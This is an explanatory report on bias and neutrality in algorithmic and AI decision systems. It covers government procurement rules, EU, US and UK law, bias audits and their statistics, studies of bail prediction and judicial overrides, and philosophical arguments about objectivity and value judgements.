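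In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their rules by March 2026. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, but the memo sets no passing score.

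According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the first draft of a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, required "commercial efforts" to comply. The June 2026 draft required vendors to ensure compliance but no longer named DEI. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports contractors' objection that they could not guarantee the neutrality of models they did not build.

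The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity and drops the ban on partisan judgements. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. The Pentagon issued guidance a day later that treats compliance with both original principles as mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The same model could therefore be subject to different neutrality terms in two government contracts.

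*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) objects mainly to weak enforcement. Vendors can test their own models and don't have to say where their training data came from, and agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation and others had complained that xAI's Grok produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Without an independent test and a stated threshold, an agency has little basis for rejecting one model as biased and keeping another.

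### Should a model match the public?

Developers could make a model's priorities match the average opinion of the people it serves. This seems democratic because it would stop a few hundred raters or a company's staff from deciding what matters to everybody else, but a perfect match would include the public's prejudices. Santurkar and colleagues therefore warn developers not to set a target for their alignment score, which measures how closely a model's opinions match the public's.

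A majority can also care only slightly about what it prefers. Suppose a council can provide either a car park, which would save each of 900 townspeople one hour a month, or a bus, which would save each of 100 villagers 20 hours a month. If everyone backs the option that helps them, 90% will choose the car park, even though it would save 900 hours a month in total and the bus would save 2,000. A model that always gave the majority's answer would never recommend the bus. One that reproduced the full spread of opinion would recommend it one time in ten, so the council could get a different answer each time it asked.

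The council would also have to choose which population to poll. For an aid programme, it could poll the taxpayers who fund it or the people who receive the aid, and their priorities may differ. And many poll answers are first reactions to questions people have barely considered.

Citizens' assemblies address this last problem by giving a cross-section of the public time to discuss an issue. Mazeika and colleagues tried to imitate one. They drew profiles from American census data, gave each person an equal chance of belonging to either main party, and had a Llama model vote as six of these citizens on each question. They then trained a smaller Llama model on the votes, which raised its agreement with the simulated majority from 73.2% to 90.6%.

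This shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences, but the new preferences may not match those of Americans. A model simulated the voters, who voted without discussion. The researchers had also told the model not to assume that Democrats were far left or that Republicans were moderate, which is itself a judgement about what the parties' supporters believe.

A model could present several sets of values instead of choosing one. For the health board, it could rank the three options separately by lives saved, years of life saved, and help to the worst-off. If suicide prevention came first on two lists and second on the third, the board might agree on it without settling its disagreement about values. Someone still has to choose which views to include, and giving equal space to two factual claims is misleading when the evidence supports only one. A system that must rank hundreds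 of cases a day in a single order also cannot leave the choice of values to its reader each time.

The board could instead tell the model to answer as a particular group would, such as local pensioners. In the OpinionQA experiments, such instructions brought most models' answers only modestly closer to the group's. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) warns that a model may reduce a group to a caricature. Pensioners disagree with one another about dementia care, and the board can ask them directly for their views.

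A written policy is a better guide than an imitation of a group. The board could decide in public that every year of life counts equally, or that people without family come first, and include that rule in the request. Residents could then object to the rule or check whether the ranking follows from it. The board would also have to test whether the model applies the rule, using pairs of cases for which it already knows the answer. A model's choices can contradict local policy, as most models' choices did in St. Louis.

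## What do the law and auditors require, and what can an audit show?

A health board can choose its own priorities only within the law. Most of the laws that affect rankings are older than AI and prohibit discrimination regardless of the tool an organisation uses. Newer laws regulate AI directly, and in 2026 lawmakers delayed or narrowed two of the best known.

### "Sufficiently representative" data in Europe

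The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in public benefits, emergency triage, hiring, policing and courts. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must train and test these systems on data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the groups and place in which the system will operate.

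The article sets no minimum share for any group and doesn't specify whether the data must be a miniature of the population or just cover each group. The standard depends on the system's purpose, so a sample with extra villagers could meet it, and an exact miniature could fail if it had too few villagers for the system to learn from. The Commission's own summary of the article leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

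Article 10 also covers faults that can't be found by counting the groups in a dataset. Developers need procedures for stating what they assume the data measure, and at that stage someone ought to notice if costs are being used as a proxy for illness. They must also look for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in predictive policing.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for most stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already in use before the duties start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly,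 but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city could therefore keep using an unchanged welfare score until mid-2030 without meeting Article 10, while a private insurer could keep using its own unchanged score indefinitely.

The missing standards matter because developers who follow an approved standard can presume that they comply with the law. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a draft standard that would define measures of representativeness. A companion standard on bias is also unfinished, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

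European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, which developers may need to check for bias. The new Article 4a, a part of the Omnibus that already applies, allows them to use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An earlier version covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the new one also covers organisations that use those systems and developers and users of other AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the article does not require these newly covered groups to test for bias.

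The conditions are strict. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must record why. It must also control access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Read literally, the conditions on sharing and deletion could obstruct an audit. An outside auditor might have to send tests for the developer to run, as journalists did in Amsterdam, and a service that deletes its ethnicity data after one correction cannot easily check for bias again a year later.

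### Disparate impact in the United States

American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of race or sex and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule excludes one group more than another. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding any intent to discriminate.

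Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into employment law in 1991. An applicant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that a less harmful alternative would have worked. A biased label would weaken the employer's defence, because a score that predicts the wrong thing is hard to defend as job-related.

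In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows, arguing that the rules push organisations towards racial balancing. The order could not repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue. People turned away by schools and other federally funded bodies have less recourse, because in 2001 the Supreme Court stopped private disparate-impact suits under the main civil rights law for such bodies. They depend on enforcement by federal agencies, which are withdrawing from it. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that from July the department would treat harm to one group of students as discrimination only if it was intentional. *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, followed in August. According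 to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that such cases exceeded its authority and effectively forced companies to decide by race.

This objection is partly right, because equalising selection rates usually requires separate cut-offs. But the doctrine never required equal rates, since an employer could keep a test that predicted performance. The risk is that cautious employers would equalise the rates anyway to avoid a lawsuit.

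In 2024 the federal health department told hospitals that receive its money to make reasonable efforts, by May 2025, to identify patient-care decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify tools might not cover a score built only from past costs and diagnoses of physical illness, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

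The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) points out that civil rights enforcement in health care relies mainly on individual complaints, but a patient whom an algorithm refuses can't see how it treated thousands of others. The paper proposes nurse-led audits and public impact statements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

### Notice instead of testing

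Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required organisations to take steps against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked it in April 2026, and in May the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still cited the repealed law two months later.

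From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to describe the categories of data they trained a system on. Organisations must tell people when a system influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. Anyone refused can get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong facts and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. They cannot demand a correction of the score itself.

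The act does not require a test for bias. Most hospitals and health insurers are exempt, except when they hire staff, so the act would mostly not cover a patient score based on cost. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and an organisation cannot defend itself by blaming the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the act funds less than half a post for the office. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw wants businesses to have at least another year to prepare.

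California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's but apply to fewer systems. They cover only technology that makes a decision without human involvement, whereas Colorado's also cover technology that assists a person (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a letting agent reads every file and can overrule the score, the agency is outside California's rules but could still fall under Colorado's.

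### The British duty to find out

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A rule that puts people of one age, sex or race at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by using facial recognition software without finding out whether it was biased by race or sex. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable but did not accept as an excuse for the police. A council that buys a care score therefore can't rely on the seller's assurance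 that the score is fair.

Proposals for the health service go further but are not binding. In *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), the NHS Race and Health Observatory calls for patients from diverse communities to be involved early in the NHS's use of AI. Its call appeared in September alongside recommendations from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

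### New York's impact ratios

New York City requires a specific calculation. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for any automated hiring tool that the city's law covers. They must publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

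If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of a problem, so the tool would have to select at least 24% of women to pass. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.67 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in court. The federal benchmark may disappear. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is close to withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the 1978 ones.

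The ratio depends on how many people the tool selects, as it did in the Toronto child welfare records. For tools that give scores, New York's rules count everyone above the median as selected, which can hide a gap among the top scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The ratio at the median is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio falls to about 0.59.

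Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, where the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and outsiders can't check that decision.

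New York City has done little to check whether companies comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had received two complaints in two years, as one would expect if applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

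### A fuller audit

An impact ratio uses no information about who needed a place or would have done the job well. Suppose the county hires an auditor to check whether the care service's score is fair to villagers. She first defines the decision: who is on the list, what they might receive, how many places there are and who makes the final offer. From this she knows to test the top 100 and to ask about villagers whom no doctor referred. Measuring the dataset's composition can help her find gaps, but she cannot use it to determine whether the decisions are fair.

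Next she checks the label. The model predicts emergency admissions, so she needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on living near the hospital. Nurses could visit a random sample of townspeople and villagers with the same score and compare their health.

Patients' home addresses are on file, but their ethnicity may not be. The auditor can ask patients for it or link the files to another register. Some analysts guess ethnicity from names and addresses, and their mistakes usually make differences between groups look smaller than they are. American employers may soon have less of this information. According to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has voted to propose ending the requirement that employers report their workers' demographics.

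Because the service offers help, she then compares the share of people in need whom it missed in each group. Next, she checks whether equal scores meant equal risk across the groups. She also compares the coordinator's offers with the ranking and checks whether support worked equally well in both places. If the service used a language model, she would add a counterfactual audit. She should decide which gap matters most before she sees the results, because she will probably find a gap on at least one measure.

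Amsterdam's model passed its main fairness test before the pilot and then showed the opposite bias on live applications. The care service should therefore repeat the comparisons after launch, every year and after each change to the model, and agree in advance on what result would make it stop using the model.

### When the group is small

Suppose the service reaches 30% of townspeople in need but only 20% of villagers in need. That is a serious gap, but one year of records may not reveal it. Of the year's 1,000 referrals, 200 people are in need, 162 from the town and 38 from the villages. Even if the auditor could identify all 200, the standard error of the difference would be

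√(0.3 × 0.7/162 + 0.2 × 0.8/38) = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points

The margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 14.5 points, which is larger than the gap. An audit of one year's records would find a statistically significant difference only about 27% of the time. The auditor would need more than four years of records to raise that to 80%. Doubling the number of townspeople would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 38 villagers.

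Small numbers can also make a fair tool look biased. If a tool selects 30% of a large group and each of 50 people in a small group has the same 30% chance, the tool will fail the four-fifths rule about one time in seven. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids these false alarms but means nobody checks the tool's effect on that group.

An auditor should therefore publish the range of gaps that the data allow. In the example, a typical result would be "between 4 points in the villagers' favour and 24 points against them". A manager who reads only "no significant difference" could easily take it as proof that the score is fair.

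### Can an audit approve the wrong objective?

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the system's objective. The paper calls this "bias laundering". The institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, the system passes its tests, and the choice returns to the public with an auditor's approval. The main example is the American health score that predicted costs.

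The impact ratio would have been a poor measure in that case. The table shows what the results of Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment with different labels would mean for a group of 10,000 patients, 12% of whom are Black. Each model selects 3% of the 10,000.

| Label | Black patients selected | White patients selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 42 of 1,200 (3.5%) | 258 of 8,800 (2.9%) | 0.83 |
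| Active chronic conditions | 80 of 1,200 (6.7%) | 220 of 8,800 (2.5%) | 0.37 |

An auditor who knew only the ratios would wrongly recommend the cost model, because it passes the four-fifths rule while the model that finds more of the sick patients fails.

The draft European standard on bias could have a similar weakness. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it includes bias that is "unwanted" by the developer and user according to their own specification of the system. A model specified to predict costs has no unwanted bias in that sense if it predicts them equally well for everyone.

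Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to answer four further questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They would add these questions to existing assessments and public contracts. Answering the first would have required somebody to justify using costs as a measure of need. But unless someone has the power to reject the answers, an organisation can answer all four confidently and change nothing, as some dataset makers do with their documentation.

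Ragnedda and Ruiu's own example counts against them, because measurement exposed the fault in it. The cost label seemed reasonable to the people who built and bought the score until researchers compared the health of patients with equal scores. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) makes the same case for keeping employers' demographic reports. Without group data, an employer can deny a disparity and nobody can prove otherwise.

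This reply is right about the health score, but the comparison worked because the researchers had a measure of illness separate from the label and a hospital willing to share its records. People can also recognize some bad objectives without measuring anything. British patients objected to the liver score's five-year limit before the scheme had produced any results to audit. In Amsterdam, the council of benefit recipients objected to the screening itself, so making the model more accurate or better balanced would not have resolved their objection.

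## Can a system trained on human data be neutral or objective?

People who defend a computer-generated ranking often call it objective. The word can mean at least four things, and a system can be objective in some of these senses but not others.

| Claim about the system | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the same output for the same input | Repeated runs produce the same order | The order changes from run to run |
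| Its predictions match the facts | In new cases, outcomes occur about as often as predicted | The label differs from the target |
| It favours no group | Groups do equally well on a criterion stated in advance | A gap on that criterion, or a good argument for a different one |
| It involves no value judgement | Any reasonable person would have had to build it the same way | Another defensible choice would have put different people first |

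The first claim resembles what historians call mechanical objectivity. Chasalow and Levy find it in Kiaer's early surveys, which chose some people by the first letter of their surname so that nobody could give preference to a particular class or occupation. A strict rule prevents that kind of favouritism, but a hospital that treated patients in alphabetical order would be consistent while ignoring how ill they were.

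The second claim is hard to support when the outcome is an event in someone's life. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why such predictions are often surprisingly inaccurate. Even a score based on the best possible use of the records can be wrong about many people.

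### Bail decisions in New York

The case for algorithms rests mainly on a comparison with people. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict this risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. They used data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013.

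The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest. Of those released, 56% missed a court date, compared with 15% of all released defendants. This does not prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because a lenient judge may knowingly release high-risk defendants. Also, no one knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem.

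Kleinberg and colleagues got around both difficulties by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Within a courthouse, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, whereas strict judges who ranked risk well would have jailed the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the others jailed an extra 13% of defendants and cut missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same cut with an extra 6.3% of defendants jailed. This comparison is convincing because it only considers jailing more people, so it doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

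The researchers then simulated letting the model make every decision. If it released as many people as the judges did, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. If it allowed as many missed court dates as the judges did, the number of people jailed would fall by 41.9%, from 264 to about 154 of every 1,000 defendants.

These larger figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. But the judges may have noticed warning signs that were not in the files. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also tried the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains shrank to about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer people in jail.

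The model did not use race. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed. When the researchers capped each group's numbers at the judges' level, the model would still have prevented almost as many missed court dates, so in this case greater accuracy did not require a larger racial disparity.

The simulation also assumes that judges would always follow the model, which nobody tested in a courtroom. Courthouse News reports a more cautious estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who studied the same city and found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. That minimum is compatible with the larger gains in the simulation, but it does not establish that most judges make such mistakes.

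Even with a perfect forecast, a court would have to decide how many people to jail for each missed court date prevented. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as a normative choice. They chose to study bail because its legal purpose is unusually narrow. A model that predicted reoffending better than judges would not necessarily produce better prison sentences, since sentences also serve to punish and deter.

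### Noise in human judgement

To find out why the judges did worse, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. This model used only the files, while the judges also saw the defendants. If the judges had learned something useful from a defendant's manner or appearance, they should have done better than the model.

A model trained to imitate the judges made better decisions than the judges did. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants, compared with the most lenient fifth, and cut missed court dates by 9.9%. The model could have achieved the same cut by jailing an extra 4.7%. The decisions of models that imitated a single judge were also better than the actual decisions, so the gain did not come only from averaging many opinions. Whatever the judges were responding to in the courtroom seems to have made their decisions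 worse on average.

Other influences have even less to do with the case. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* lists hunches, prejudice and the results of a favourite football team among the things that can sway officials. It doubts that more consistent, better-informed decisions would be a step backwards. Consistency helped in New York because the judges' usual pattern was better than their departures from it. If the judges had usually treated one group too harshly, a system imitating them would have done so more consistently.

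### When staff overrule a score

In most public services, a person can overrule the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm alone would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. This separates skill from leniency, so judges aren't rated worse merely for preferring to release more people.

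On average, overruling the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overruling it at random. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

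A court could use these results to restrict who may overrule the algorithm, but it would need each judge's record. The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement.

Some people override an algorithm's recommendations because they disagree with its goal. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges given risk scores for sentencing departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Counting such departures as errors would assume that reducing risk was the only legitimate goal.

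Discretion can also add bias. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, and that racial disparities in release grew. By contrast, *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which showing workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores.

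A person in the loop is not an independent check on an AI system, because the system's score influences that person's decision. People may follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because it protects the judge from blame if the defendant reoffends. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a tool for telling liver cancers apart that made pathologists more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

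### What an investigator can examine

A court may want to know whether an employer that rejected a woman would have hired a man with the same record. The manager may lie or may not know. In classic experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but they insisted that the others had made no difference.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that this kind of question is easier to answer when an algorithm makes the choice. An investigator can run a counterfactual audit and examine both the training data and the outcome the developers told the program to predict. The investigator can then trace a gap between groups to the chosen outcome, the available features, or differences that existed before anyone applied. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they traced the gap in the American health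 score to its cost label.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept that the only way to find out what a complex program will do is to run it. The argument depends on the organisation keeping its data and models and letting outsiders test them, rather than on anyone being able to read the code. They want the law to require organisations to keep these records and allow testing, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Even Amsterdam, which was unusually open about Smart Check, could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

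Being able to inspect a system gives people a better chance of discovering which of the four claims is false, but it does not make the system objective in any of the four senses. The same paper calls it naive, and even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective", because people choose the data and the goal.

### Bias built into software

In an influential 1996 account, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three sources of bias in computer systems. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or from design decisions. Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their circumstances change.

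One of their examples was airline booking software that listed connections on a single airline ahead of connections between two airlines. Many foreign airlines needed an American partner for the domestic part of a journey, so their flights often appeared on later screens, which travel agents seldom reached. The order of the list and the size of the screen were enough to put these airlines at a disadvantage, even if nobody disliked them.

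This is good evidence against the assumption that software is neutral because it has no feelings about anyone, but it does not prove that every system must be biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, and they wanted designers to treat freedom from bias as a standard of quality, alongside reliability and accuracy. That standard would make little sense if designers could not reduce bias.

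### Inductive risk

A more ambitious argument tries to show that value judgements are unavoidable. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should demand stronger evidence that a medicine contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

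The argument fits cut-offs closely. Let D be the harm of detaining someone who would have come to court, and R the harm of releasing someone who does not come. If a defendant has a probability p of missing court, the expected harm of a mistake is (1 − p)D if the judge detains and pR if the judge releases. Detention is the better choice when pR is larger, which means when

p > D/(D + R)

| Which mistake is worse? | Detain if the risk is above |
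|---|---|
| Both are equally bad | 50% |
| Wrongful detention is four times as bad | 80% |
| Wrongful release is four times as bad | 20% |

No quantity of court records can determine the ratio of D to R. A developer who labels everyone above 50% "high risk" has chosen a ratio, perhaps without noticing.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report the probability and leave the decision to others. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* gives a modern version of this division of labour, arguing that a prediction affects people only through a policy or decision rule, such as a bank's rule for granting loans. On this view, the estimate of 30% can be free of values even though the cut-off is not.

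Rudner had anticipated the reply. He thought that to report 30%, a scientist must already have accepted that the evidence for that number is good enough. In 2000 Heather Douglas added that scientists also make such decisions earlier, for instance when a pathologist decides whether a borderline tissue sample shows a tumour. Amsterdam's staff faced the same kind of decision when they labelled past cases "investigation worthy". Gabbrielle Johnson has extended the argument to machine learning. Using reoffending scores as her main case, she argues that values enter the design of the model as well as the data and the final decisions.

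The argument succeeds for labels that require judgement and for cut-offs, but it is less persuasive about the step between them, estimating how likely the outcome is. Once the developers have chosen a label and a population, it is a factual question whether 30% of the people with a given score have the outcome, and people with opposite values can check the answer together.

It also fits a service with fixed capacity less well. The care service stops at 100 people because it has 100 places, so nobody has to weigh one kind of error against the other to set the cut-off. The value judgements there are made in setting the budget and choosing what to rank people by.

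### Is it legitimate to decide by prediction?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of systems, those that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision on the prediction. They found 47 examples and examined eight, including COMPAS, Optum's health score and a score for child maltreatment. They raise seven objections:

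- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The label may not measure the target.
- The training data may not match the people scored.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Technical changes cannot remove unfair differences between groups.
- People cannot effectively contest their scores.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the score.

Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the seven faults come from the method itself, so developers cannot keep those promises. They conclude that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the faults. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write instead that these concerns cause the method to fail on its own terms.

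One study found that a simple model with two features predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137. The software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not between 76% and 83% of the time. A later study of the tool in use found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

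The general conclusion is harder to support, because Wang and colleagues applied seven objections to eight tools and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for 34 of the 56 combinations. They blame this largely on companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but a company's secrecy is not a reason to conclude that its tool has the fault. They also chose the eight tools for their reach and the seriousness of the decisions involved, so the results may not apply to less prominent tools.

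People share several of these faults. A judge also predicts from past cases and rarely learns what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A tool can fall short of what its developer promised and still do better than the judge. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

Bail is the hardest case for both supporters and critics of prediction. Some supporters compare such decisions to carrying an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. A court could help defendants get to their hearings instead of jailing those who might not come. The New York model ranks people by their risk of missing court but does not estimate who would turn up with help. Its simulated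 41.9% cut in jailing is therefore an improvement on how judges used jail, but it is little evidence of how much jail the city needed.

Asking developers to justify a system before it is used seems reasonable when a public body can take away someone's freedom and that person has no alternative. Wang and colleagues would ask for much less justification from a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

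### Neutrality by degrees

Some researchers accept that neutrality is impossible but still think it worth pursuing. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give three theoretical reasons why it is impossible: neutrality itself depends on particular values, such as tolerance; the middle of the political spectrum is also a political position; and declining to act helps whichever side is already stronger.

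For these reasons, no answer is neutral in every respect, but it does not follow that all answers are equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues build on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for approximating it. They were considering how chatbots answer political questions, and the last column of the table applies each technique to a waiting list.

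| Technique | What it involves | On a waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Staff get no ranking |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without an answer | Staff get a summary of each case |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Staff get several rankings |
| Output transparency | It labels the bias in an answer | The ranking comes with its weights |
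| Uniform neutrality | It answers every user alike | All staff get the same order |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their views | The order depends on who is on duty |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's overall bias | The service publishes known gaps |
| Diversity | People use many different models | Services do not all rely on one ranking |

Neutrality techniques that suit a conversation can work badly for a system that ranks patients in a queue. A chatbot can avoid taking sides by refusing to answer, but someone still has to decide which patient goes first. Reflective neutrality respects the user's opinions, but it would make patients' places in the queue depend on a stranger's politics. Even in conversation, avoidance is less neutral than it looks. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should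 go to schools. If the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement.

If no neutral point exists, it is also unclear what a system that "approximates" neutrality would be getting closer to. The most workable answer is to treat each technique as a remedy for one kind of favouritism. A developer can measure whether a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals, as the tests of even-handedness do, without knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would be.

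### Who should choose the values?

If value judgements are unavoidable, somebody with the authority to make them could do so in public. Researchers on both sides of the dispute support this view. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues think algorithms help because they put numbers on a conflict between goals. For example, a college might learn how far average first-year grades would fall if it admitted more students from poorly funded schools, and would then have to say how large a fall it would accept. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues fear that the choice will never be made in public. They warn that when a government agency buys a finished tool, it often hands over part of its policymaking to the company without realising it.

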